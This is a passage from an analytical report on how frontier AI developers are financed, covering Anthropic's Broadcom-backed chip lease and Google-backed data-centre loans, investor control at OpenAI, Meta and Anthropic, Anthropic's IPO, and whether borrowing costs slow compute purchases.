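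Beaulieu and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which a government predicts the rating it would get and enters the bond market only if that rating would make borrowing worthwhile. This creates a selection problem, because governments that expect poor terms stay away, and the terms they would have faced never appear in the data.

Suppose ten first-time borrowers would face spreads of 100, 200 and so on up to 1,000 basis points, and none has a project profitable enough to pay more than 500. Five of them borrow, at an average spread of 300. Then lenders become more cautious and add 200 basis points for everyone. Only three still borrow, at an average of 400. A researcher who looks only at completed loans sees an increase of 100, half the true increase, and misses the two borrowers who dropped out.

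To correct for this, the researchers used data from 1963 to 2008 to estimate each country's chance of having a rating, then adjusted their comparison of the ratings accordingly. In every version of the analysis, democracies were much more likely to have a rating. Countries that had defaulted before were less likely to have one, so a past default affected access to credit as well as its price.

The evidence that democracies also get better ratings is weaker. In the main comparison, their advantage appears when the researchers control for the size of the economy but disappears when they control for income per person. The researchers argue that controlling for income hides part of democracy's effect on ratings, because democracy itself makes countries richer.

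They conclude that access to credit matters more than its price, since a country that pays a high rate can still borrow. They base this ranking on reasoning and didn't measure the cost of high rates or of exclusion. Having no rating is also an imperfect sign of exclusion, because an unrated government may still borrow from a bank.

The selection problem affects the other studies too. Benczur and Ilut's sample leaves out any defaulter that no bank would lend to, so it can't show the full effect of a bad record. When newcomers in Diamond's model can't get loans at all, their exclusion isn't reflected in any price. Studies of AI financing have the same problem. If a developer can't buy compute because lenders are cautious, the missing purchase won't appear in any list of data-centre bonds.

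### What lenders were watching for

None of these studies tested whether a lender restrained a borrower from harming people outside the loan. Noteholders wanted gold for their notes, and the banks that lent to governments in the 1970s wanted their principal and interest. The comparison of political systems comes closest to examining a borrower's wider conduct, but it is also about repayment. Beaulieu and colleagues expect democracies to be more creditworthy because leaders who face checks and balances can't repudiate the debt on their own. In that argument, how a government treats its citizens or neighbours matters only if it changes the chance of default.

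## How do new AI developers borrow for computing?

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a well-documented example of a young company borrowing on this scale. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a case study by the research group Epoch AI, identifies nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since committed to the project.

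One group of lenders paid for chips for Anthropic, and others paid for the buildings that will house them. In each case a separate company borrows the money, and Anthropic promises to pay rent. Two of Anthropic's suppliers, Broadcom and Google, agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI calls this vendor-supported financing, in which a supplier uses its good credit, rather than its cash, to support a purchase from which it profits.

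### The loan for the chips

The chips are tensor processing units (TPUs). Google designs them, and Broadcom adapts the designs for manufacturing, according to Tom's Hardware. In June 2026, funds managed by the investment firm Apollo, along with its rival Blackstone and several global banks, committed $34.5 billion to buy more than one gigawatt of TPU systems.

A special purpose vehicle borrows this money, buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses the rent to pay the lenders interest and principal. According to *标杆“芯片融资”交易*, 董's Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting, an Apollo business became the vehicle's owner by putting in $800 million of equity. That is only about 2% of the total, so the equity would absorb very little of a loss before the lenders began to lose money.

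The debt has three tranches, or parts with different claims on the vehicle's money.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Order of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 point above US government bonds | Yes | Before B |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Before B |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | Last |

Banks bought the A1 tranche. Buyers of the A2 tranche included Apollo's insurance business, Athene, which wants safe debt to match what it will owe its policyholders over many years.

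The lenders committed the full $34.5 billion at the start, but they release it over a little more than a year as the racks arrive, in about 16 stages that average about $2.2 billion each. If they had paid everything on the first day and Anthropic had defaulted with half the racks installed, they would have been owed $34.5 billion and held about $17 billion of equipment. Releasing the money in stages keeps the debt and the collateral roughly equal.

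The stages look a little like the growing loans in Martinelli's model, where a new firm borrows more as it proves itself. But here the borrower gets more money when equipment is delivered, not when it has built a record of repayment. Lenders also can't reconsider at each of the 16 stages, because they have already promised the money. Some investors disliked this arrangement because money earns less when the borrower draws it slowly. The Paypers' *Apollo and Blackstone close USD 35 bln Anthropic chip deal*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that some declined to take part for this reason, though the deal closed without them.

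### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds of a sale go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom pays them any shortfall. The B lenders receive only what remains of the proceeds after the A1 and A2 lenders are repaid. In its quarterly report, Broadcom put its maximum exposure at $29 billion and said the figure will rise as racks go into service and fall as the customer pays its rent.

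The table shows who would bear the loss if Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding. It leaves out interest and the costs of the sale.

| Sale price of the racks | A1 and A2 receive from the sale | Broadcom adds | B receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | Nothing |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion | Nothing |
| $32 billion | $30 billion | Nothing | $2 billion |

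In this example, the A1 and A2 lenders lose money only if the racks sell for less than $1 billion or Broadcom can't pay. The B lenders lose everything unless the racks sell for more than $30 billion.

Press accounts differ on how much Broadcom promised. The Paypers describes a promise to cover missed interest payments, while 董 describes one to cover the whole shortfall on A1 and A2 after a sale. Broadcom's own figure of $29 billion fits the second description much better, because interest alone would never reach that amount.

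The promise is important because chips may lose value faster than the loan is repaid. Suppose lenders advance $100 for chips at 5.75% and receive equal yearly payments for five years. After two years they are still owed about $63. If the chips lose value evenly over seven years, the average life that Kohli and colleagues give, they would then be worth $71, enough to repay the loan. If they last only three years, as some people fear, they would be worth $33. A default by a leading developer might well come during a general fall in demand for AI, when used chips would sell for even less.

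The chips might stay in use after a default. Broadcom would want a new tenant or a buyer, most likely another company that trains or runs large models. Lenders who enforced their rights would therefore move the computing capacity from one developer to another, and they would have no reason to prefer a more careful developer.

### What Broadcom's promise is worth

The B lenders charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference would come to $660 million a year while the whole amount was outstanding. This is an upper estimate of what Broadcom's backstop saves, because the A2 lenders are also repaid before the B lenders. Even without the backstop, the A2 lenders would presumably have accepted less than the B lenders' 8.5%.

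The estimate depends on the price the B lenders paid. According to 董, they paid full price, but The Paypers reports that they paid 98 or 99 cents on the dollar, depending on how much they bought. If they paid 98 cents and got the principal back after five years, the effective interest rate would be about 9%, and the upper estimate would be about $780 million.

Both figures also assume that investors would have lent another $24 billion without support at about the rate they charged for $4.5 billion. They may not have been willing to lend that much. If so, Broadcom's promise mattered mainly because it made the loan larger, and the interest rates can't show how much that was worth to Anthropic.

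### The loans for the buildings

Together, five project companies have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity. The loans range from $1.3 billion for the Abernathy site to $5.7 billion for Meridian Arc. Each project company owns its building and leases it to the neocloud Fluidstack, which supplies the space to Anthropic. The money to repay the loans therefore passes from Anthropic to Fluidstack, then to the project company, and then to the lenders.

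The risks to lenders change as a project goes on, as at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site. Lenders provided $3.2 billion for it at 7.75%, or $248 million a year in interest. Until a building is finished, it earns no rent, and the lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to pay for completing it. Fluidstack then starts paying rent under a ten-year lease, and Google's support for that lease takes effect only at that point. If Fluidstack later defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt.

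Lake Mariner's lenders charge two percentage points more than the A2 lenders, even though Google backs the rent. Epoch AI suggests that the difference reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support. All of the Lake Mariner debt has that support, so there is no unsupported portion, like the B tranche, from which to estimate the support's value.

The chip loan and the building loans have separate borrowers and guarantors, but they depend heavily on the same customer, Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would lose the income it needs to pay its own rent at five sites. Broadcom and Google might then have to pay at the same time. Google, which trains its own frontier models, could end up with the leases on the buildings.

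### Whose record did the lenders judge?

In Diamond's model, a newcomer pays more to borrow because it has no record, until it has repaid several loans. Anthropic avoided most of that extra cost because lenders could rely on the racks and buildings as collateral, a contract that fixed the rent, and the promises of two companies with long histories and many sources of income. 董 reports that A1 and A2 received private credit ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range, which covers borrowers that rating agencies consider fairly safe.

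Lenders with this much protection could lend without examining Anthropic closely. According to The Paypers, investors in the deal got no early access to the accounts Anthropic was preparing for its stock-market listing. If they could commit $34.5 billion without those accounts, they had little financial reason to ask how the company tests its models.

The B lenders are the exception because they took direct exposure to Anthropic. The 8.5% they charge is the closest thing in the deal to a price for Anthropic's own credit. But they supplied only 13% of the debt, and they weren't judging Anthropic alone, since they also have a claim on the racks and would benefit if Broadcom chose to take over the lease and keep paying.

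Epoch AI concludes that a shortage of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier computing. It considers the buildout a good test of whether investors will lend against future revenue, because much of the money was arranged before Anthropic's revenue surged. The chip loan, which is more than two-thirds of the total, fits that argument less well. It closed in June 2026. By May, Anthropic's revenue was already running at more than $47 billion a year, and the company had just raised $65 billion from shareholders. Lenders were dealing with a company that had a short history but ample money, so the loan doesn't show how they would treat a weaker newcomer.

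### Why suppliers take the risk

Broadcom is helping because it sells the chips. Analysts at the bank Mizuho, cited by Tom's Hardware, estimated that Broadcom would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027. Google has a broader interest because it designs the TPUs and its parent company, Alphabet, owns roughly 14% of Anthropic. According to Capacity, this makes Google a supplier, a guarantor and a shareholder.

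A supplier can accept a much higher risk of default than a lender can, because it also profits from the sale. Suppose a customer wants $30 billion of chips, and a default would cost whoever bears the risk $15 billion. A lender that earns two points a year above its own costs makes $3 billion over five years if the customer repays. On average, it loses money if the chance of default exceeds about 17%. A chip maker with a 40% profit margin makes $12 billion upfront on the sale, so on average it comes out ahead unless the chance of default exceeds 80%. These figures are invented and assume that the chip maker would otherwise lose the sale. If chips are scarce and another customer is waiting, the chip maker gains less from supporting a risky one.

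Most of the lenders have passed their risk to Broadcom, so Broadcom has the strongest reason to watch Anthropic's finances. It could restrain Anthropic by withholding its support and so shrinking the next loan. But Broadcom is also a supplier, so if it finds something wrong, it has to weigh the possible loss against its own sales, a conflict that a bank in Diamond's monitoring model doesn't face.

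According to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both supplier and financing partner creates potential conflicts of interest that might affect Anthropic's access to computing. Suppliers therefore have power over these purchases. The warning concerns prices and hardware, and does not suggest that Broadcom would use that power to make a model safer.

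### Later and larger deals

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone planned from the start to repeat the June transaction. When announcing it, Broadcom (2026) described a platform that would finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing by the end of 2028 for frontier developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI.

The next deal came in October 2026. Khaleej Times' *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* (2026) reports that Blackstone, Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley will finance $63 billion of Broadcom chips and networking equipment for Anthropic. A new special purpose vehicle will buy the equipment and lease it out. Deliveries begin in 2027, when Anthropic (2026) expected the first capacity from its April agreement with Google and Broadcom.

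The senior debt is about $43.5 billion, and Broadcom again supports it, this time by promising to make up for a fall in the equipment's value. The remaining $19.5 billion or so is junior debt, which is 31% of the total, compared with 13% in June. Khaleej Times mentions Broadcom's support only for the senior lenders. If the junior lenders have no such support, the amount investors will lend relying largely on Anthropic's rent and the equipment has more than quadrupled in under five months.

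A repayment record can't explain much of that increase, because the first racks only went into service in mid-2026. Anthropic's growth and its coming stock-market listing are more likely reasons. Epoch AI expects a record to matter later, as rent arrives on time and investors become more comfortable with such loans.

Broadcom may be unable to keep backing so large a share of the loans. At the June price, 20 gigawatts would require up to about $700 billion of loans, and Broadcom would have to back more than $550 billion to maintain the same proportion as before. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in May 2026, so even its original $29 billion promise equals about eight months of cash at that rate. Old promises will shrink as customers pay their rent, but Moody's has warned that Broadcom's risk would grow if it took on several such deals in a short period.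 Broadcom would also have to pay out just as it was losing one of its biggest customers. If suppliers reach their limit, developers will have to borrow more on their own record.

Both of these loans are for Anthropic, although the platform's announcement also names OpenAI. OpenAI has sought similar help from another chip maker, Nvidia. Capacity reports that the two companies have discussed a $250 billion backstop for a data-centre campus in Ohio.

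Broadcom has also agreed to act as a lender, under an agreement that took effect in March 2026. It will accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes (promises to pay later) in place of rent on chips. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, explains that Anthropic cannot draw the money in cash. The notes could cover about a third of a five-year lease worth $125.2 billion, and they can convert into Anthropic shares. Interest at 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of notes left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

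### What lenders asked for in return

The protections in these deals are mostly familiar. Lenders to the chip vehicle receive principal from the rent during the five years, rather than waiting until the end, when the chips will be old. Lenders to the data centres wanted an established company behind the lease and, at Lake Mariner, a builder that had promised to finish the work.

Broadcom asked Anthropic for more protection on the notes. Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add to it. Notes issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period" carry 13% interest instead of 9%. Reuters adds that certain defaults could make a large part of Anthropic's lease payments due at once and limit its use of the $42 billion to pay them. Anthropic would then need cash urgently while having less access to credit, so it has a strong reason to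 avoid a default.

Those defaults can be failures of "performance" as well as failures to pay, so a company that pays on time can still be penalized for breaking another promise. In principle, that promise could be about safety.

None of the protections described above concerns how Anthropic tests its models, guards them against theft or decides when to release them. Such terms could still exist in the private loans, which are confidential, or in the commercial agreements, which Anthropic published with large parts blacked out. However, the rule it relied on allows a company to withhold only information that is immaterial, meaning not important to investors. A safety condition that could cut off $42 billion of credit would be hard to call immaterial, so the blacked-out passages are unlikely to contain one.

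Some of the terms may even make caution more expensive. Anthropic plans to spend $518 billion on computing over the coming years, and cash.ch's *Broadcom leiht Anthropic Milliarden für Anmietung seiner Chips* reports that the company must pay about 80% of this whether or not it needs the capacity. The $125.2 billion lease alone averages about $25 billion a year, so if Anthropic delayed a new model for three months because of a safety problem, it would still owe about $6 billion in rent for that period. It could use the chips to run its existing models or to study the problem, but the revenue it had expected from the new model would arrive late.

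## How do equity investors judge new AI developers, and what control do they get?

Investors who buy shares in a six-month-old AI developer judge it largely by what its founders did before, because the company has no repayment record and often no product. They also have nothing like the chips, buildings and promises from Broadcom and Google that Anthropic's lenders could fall back on.

### What a founder's past predicts

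Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2010), in *Performance persistence in entrepreneurship*, measured how much that past reveals. They studied 8,753 founders of 3,796 companies that received venture capital, mostly between 1986 and 2000. A company counted as a success if it had gone public, or filed to do so, by the end of 2007. Founders whose previous company had succeeded had a 30% chance of succeeding again. First-time founders had a 21% chance, and founders who had failed before had a 22% chance. (The 18% for first-time founders in strategy+business comes from an older draft.)

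If a success pays the same whoever founded the company, and a failure pays nothing, then a proven founder's 30% chance of success, compared with 21%, justifies paying about 43% more for the same stake. Even so, seven in ten proven founders do not succeed by this measure.

A founder's record depends partly on timing. Of the computer start-ups founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. Gompers and colleagues treat good timing as a skill rather than luck, because founders who picked a good industry and year the first time tended to do so again. They think a reputation for success then makes further success more likely, because engineers join and customers buy from founders they expect to succeed. A well-known AI founder may attract researchers and chip suppliers in the same way.

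A draft of the study, *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2009), also found that 62% of repeat founders received their first venture capital at an early stage, for example while still developing a product, compared with 46% of first-time founders. The venture firm's experience made little difference for previously successful founders, who succeeded 32.2% of the time with a more experienced firm and 31.6% with a less experienced one. For first-time founders, the rates were 20.9% and 14.3%. A proven founder therefore risks little by turning away an investor who asks for too much control.

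Failure also harms a founder less than default harms a borrower in Diamond's model. Founders who had failed did about as well as first-time founders, so investors had no reason to refuse to fund them. The comparison covers only failed founders who found new backers, and others may have found none. It also measures only commercial success, so a founder whose first company harmed people before going public would count as successful.

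### Companies funded on their founders' names

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. The company said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people. It raised $1 billion that September, reportedly at a valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025, reportedly at $32 billion. One of the partners, Daniel Gross, left for Meta a few months later. The company still had no product at the end of 2025.

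Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. By July it had raised about $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Its first product, a tool for adapting existing models, came out in October 2025. Several co-founders then left, including two who returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Murati reportedly kept a board vote that outweighs all the other directors' votes combined, so her investors put in their money before the company had a product and without enough board votes to overrule her.

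A 43% premium for a good record can't explain prices this high. Suppose investors gave Safe Superintelligence a 30% chance of success and expected nothing otherwise. At a $32 billion valuation, the company would have to be worth at least $107 billion if it succeeded for them to break even on average. They were betting mainly on how much a success would be worth, and they believed this company had a chance because of its founder's reputation.

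These founders had also built their reputations at someone else's company or as part of a large team, which is not quite the record that Gompers and colleagues measured. The closest evidence they cite is Chatterji's study of medical-device companies, which found that former employees of prominent firms tended to get funding sooner and at better valuations.

### Formal and informal control

Formal control consists of rights that an investor could ask a court to enforce. Shares may carry votes, and a large investor may negotiate a board seat or a veto over particular decisions, such as a sale of the company. An investor can also attach conditions to the next round of funding instead of refusing it outright.

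SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, used that last right in 2025. It led a funding round for OpenAI worth up to $40 billion, which could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October. It had wanted to restructure anyway, so the condition may only have made the change more urgent, but the case shows that an investor can make funding depend on a governance change. This demand favoured investors, because the old structure had capped their returns.

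Informal control is influence an investor has without a formal right. An investor that also supplies computing can delay providing more, and a reputable investor can discourage others by leaving. A large technology company can also hire away a developer's staff.

### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no board seat and no vote on the dismissal. It learned of the decision only shortly before the public did.

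Other investors had no greater say. OpenAI had told them in its terms to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the terms put the non-profit's mission ahead of their returns. They had the right to refuse to invest more. Some looked into suing, but the terms would have made a lawsuit hard to win.

Microsoft used informal power instead. On 20 November, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. According to the letter, Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. Late on 21 November, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

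The staff's threat to leave made Microsoft's offer dangerous to the board. Microsoft already had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology and supplied the computers that ran it, but it lacked the people. If Altman and Brockman had been the only ones to move, the board would still have had a working company. With nearly everyone ready to go, Microsoft could have rebuilt OpenAI in-house, leaving the directors in control of very little. The employees were loyal to Altman, but they also had a financial motive, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

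The episode shows that investors without votes can help reverse a board's decision within five days. It is weaker evidence that they can act as a check on safety. The board's announcement named no dispute over a dangerous model, so the episode doesn't show that investors overruled a safety decision. Investors and staff also wanted the same outcome. If an investor wanted to stop a training run, few employees might sign a letter in support, because they would be giving up work they believe in and perhaps part of the value of their shares.

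Microsoft later obtained a seat on the new board as an observer without a vote, and gave it up in July 2024.

### Founder votes at Meta

A company can also limit its investors' control by selling them shares with fewer votes. Meta sells the public shares with one vote each, while its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the shares that carry ten. If a founder owns 14% of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else has one-vote shares, the founder has 1.4 ÷ (1.4 + 0.86), or 62%, of the votes. Zuckerberg's position is close to this, so he can win any ordinary vote alone.

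Such votes protect a founder from shareholders who want faster profits, but also from those who want less harm. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Meta spent years resisting shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over the issue. The shareholders had identified a risk that proved expensive, but they couldn't make the company act on it.

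### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic divides control between its founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, describes five main classes of stock.

| Class | Holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary investors | One per share, together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
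| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

Each of the seven co-founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide any general matter. Together they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, based on the shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. That is roughly 13% of the shares that existed at the listing, or 9% counting shares that employees and others may still receive.

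Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders' votes decide who fills the other seats. Investors used to be able to end the trust arrangement by a supermajority, according to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June 2026. The blogger thezvi, who read the company's filing closely, writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that in the listed company, the power to overrule the trust belongs to the founders and employees acting together. He thinks the trust is a good governance body in general but doubts that it is equipped to judge AI safety.

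Founder control can end if too few founders stay. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. Ordinary shareholders would then have more influence, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would divide into three groups, each serving three years. An investor who wanted to replace directors would have to win votes over several years, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

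Google and Amazon, the investors with the most informal power over Anthropic, have the fewest votes. They supply its computing and each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, but they receive Class N shares, which give them no vote on purchases of compute.

### The stock-market listing

Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It had priced them at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

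At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares still due to employees and others. Buyers accepted a permanent minority of the votes and still paid more than the company had first asked, though they might have paid even more for shares with real control.

The sale has also made Anthropic less dependent on its next funding round. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* notes that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held most of it. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September. Anthropic's own share of the public sale adds about $79.4 billion, and a private sale of shares to Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and two other chip companies adds another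 $26 billion. The total, about $237 billion, is more than three times the $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay within a year under its purchase contracts and leases. Even if every investor refused it money, it could keep buying compute for some time.

The filing gives shareholders one right that concerns more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and a stated public purpose, which is the responsible development of AI. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty if together they hold 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,100 shares, which many funds could hold. But courts defer to directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, so a suit over an ordinary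 judgement about safety would probably fail. People outside the company who are harmed can't sue on this ground.

In the filing, Anthropic also warns shareholders that its caution may cost them money. Reuters saw an earlier draft, which said that the corporate structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests and lower the value of its shares. The risk factors run to about 94 pages and include misaligned behaviour by Anthropic's own models and a catastrophe too costly for the company to insure against. Publishing these warnings makes Anthropic harder to sue, both for putting safety before profit and if one of the risks comes true.

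How much caution to expect from Anthropic is less clear. On the day of the listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that the company would take as long as necessary to train and release its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. thezvi finds the filing much less bold, saying it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and treats slowing frontier development as something the whole industry must do together. The filing also presents using AI to build better AI as essential to keeping up with rivals. Amodei's promise is more recent than the filing, but shareholders have no vote they could use to hold him to it.

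### Do investors force developers to maximise profit?

Some writers on AI governance think structures like Anthropic's will give way to commercial pressure. They argue that the large investors and technology companies that pay for frontier models expect a return, so a cloud company that can supply either of two developers will favour the one more likely to release and sell its models. A developer that holds back for safety then loses computing power to a less careful rival, whatever its charter says. On this view, OpenAI's board found in 2023 that it could exercise its legal powers only as long as they didn't threaten the business. An expert quoted in Fortune expects the pressure to continue. If OpenAI's structure lowered its share price in a stock market listing, he wouldn't be surprised if the company asked state attorneys general to revise the agreement they reached in October 2025.

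Others doubt that investors have so much power over particular decisions. Markets reward profitable companies on average and over many years, but in the meantime investors often fail to stop their companies from making ruinous mistakes. Investors' wishes matter little if developers have freed themselves from their investors. The founders' votes at Anthropic and Meta and Anthropic's $237 billion support this view.

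The two sides are partly talking about different lengths of time. If Anthropic decided next month to delay a model, its shareholders could do nothing except sell. Over several years, the company is less free. The Tech Portal puts its commitments to purchases and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, which is almost four times the cash described above. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than the payments due in the next twelve months. The founders' votes protect them from a shareholder revolt, but the company still has to grow or find new investors to meet the obligations it chose to take on.

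On either view, shareholders are unlikely to be much of a check on AI developers. If investors have power, they have mostly used it to protect the business, as Microsoft did in 2023. If they have little, developers can ignore investors who care about safety as easily as those who care only about short-term profits.

### How much did early safety-minded money matter?

Anthropic's first investors were unusual in caring about safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on the risks of AI, led Anthropic's first large funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook with similar concerns, also took part. The crypto exchange FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares.

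Tallinn thinks his money made little difference to whether Anthropic existed. He argues that prominent AI founders raise money easily and that venture capital firms would have supplied as much if he had declined, perhaps at a better price for the company. He concedes that safety-minded backers may have helped it recruit its first staff. His critics reply that Anthropic relied on the goodwill of people worried about AI, and that it might have lost much of its early support if they had jointly refused to back it.

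Tallinn has an interest in believing that his investment did no harm, but his claim about the money fits the evidence that proven founders do equally well with different backers. It also fits the later rounds for Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, mainly because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans, and the company raised its money anyway.

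The early investors' terms may have been harder to find elsewhere than their money. As Tallinn understands it, the founders did not want venture capital's profit motive to play a big part in their early strategy. Venture firms might have asked for board seats or vetoes that would have made the later trust harder to set up. If so, the early investors helped mainly by leaving the founders free, but this also left the investors with little power to object later.

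Tallinn's policy is to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. For years he could spend little of his gains from Anthropic, because he had few ways to sell shares in a private company. The listing makes selling easier, but most existing holders must wait up to 180 days before they can sell all their shares, and the co-founders and largest holders must wait up to a year.

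## Do lenders' refusals and prices slow purchases of computing?

A company that borrows $8 billion for chips and repays it in equal yearly amounts over five years pays $1.90 billion a year at 6% interest and $2.22 billion at 12%. Doubling the rate raises the yearly payment by only 17%, because most of each payment goes towards the $8 billion itself.

Whether the extra 17% stops the purchase depends on what the chips earn. If they bring in $2.4 billion a year after running costs, the company can afford any rate up to about 15%. If they bring in $2 billion, the purchase is profitable at 6% but loses money at 12%. Higher rates therefore stop only the least profitable purchases. They have a larger effect on purchases of things that last longer than chips. Over 20 years, a term that might suit a building, an increase from 6% to 12% raises the yearly payment by 54%.

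Companies usually put off borrowing when it becomes expensive. *AI issuers upend debt market safety valve as borrowing costs rise* (Vossos, 2026) describes Bloomberg data showing that, in the ten years to 2025, sales of high-grade bonds tended to fall when yields rose. In 2026, both rose. By early October, companies had sold $1.69 trillion of US corporate bonds, about 30% more than a year earlier, although the average yield had climbed about 1.2 percentage points to 5.97%.

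Hans Mikkelsen, a credit strategist at TD Securities, called this supply of debt "price-insensitive", citing mergers as well as AI. Hyperscalers expect such large profits from AI that an extra percentage point of interest hardly changes their plans. Strategists at the hedge fund Sona thought that if spreads widened by 0.25 to 0.75 percentage points, hyperscalers would mostly switch to shorter bonds and keep borrowing.

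The 30% figure doesn't prove this by itself. It covers all companies, and heavy borrowing pushes yields up, so borrowing and yields could rise together even if AI companies would have borrowed still more at lower rates. The behaviour of other borrowers is better evidence. In one week of October, US companies sold only $11.4 billion of bonds, though dealers had expected $25 billion to $30 billion. A banker at MUFG, a Japanese bank, said clients were holding back deals because of "sticker shock". Higher rates did discourage borrowing, but apparently among companies that had less to gain from it than the hyperscalers.

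Customers have also been paying more for computing. Nitin Agrawal, finance chief of the neocloud CoreWeave, said in early December that the company was renting out its older chips at 30% to 50% above the original contract prices. MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Sees Under $5 Billion in New Capital Needed for 2027 Backlog* reports his further claim that profit margins on new contracts were 5 to 10 percentage points higher than on comparable earlier ones, even after accounting for more expensive hardware and credit. He was speaking to investors and had good reason to sound confident. But if rents have risen by close to that much, the increase would more than cover the 17% in the example.

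### A refusal in Texas

Lenders can also refuse to lend, whatever interest rate they are offered. In Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe had borrowed about $10 billion to build a data-centre complex that Oracle leases and OpenAI uses. When Crusoe wanted to expand it, lenders balked at having Oracle as the tenant, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *Oracle’s Deluge of AI Debt Pushes Wall Street to the Limit*. Crusoe leased the expansion to Microsoft instead.

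Part of the trouble was that most banks limit how much they will risk on a single counterparty, meaning a company whose payments they depend on. A bank that arranges a very large construction loan normally sells most of it to other banks and investors, a practice called syndication, and each of those buyers has such a limit. Oracle had agreed to supply OpenAI with computing under a $300 billion contract, and several developers borrowed to build the sites. One of them, Vantage, borrowed $38 billion for campuses in Texas and Wisconsin, and another raised about $18 billion for a site in New Mexico. The borrowers were different companies, but Oracle was the tenant each time, so a buyer's share of any of these loans counted toward its limit for Oracle.

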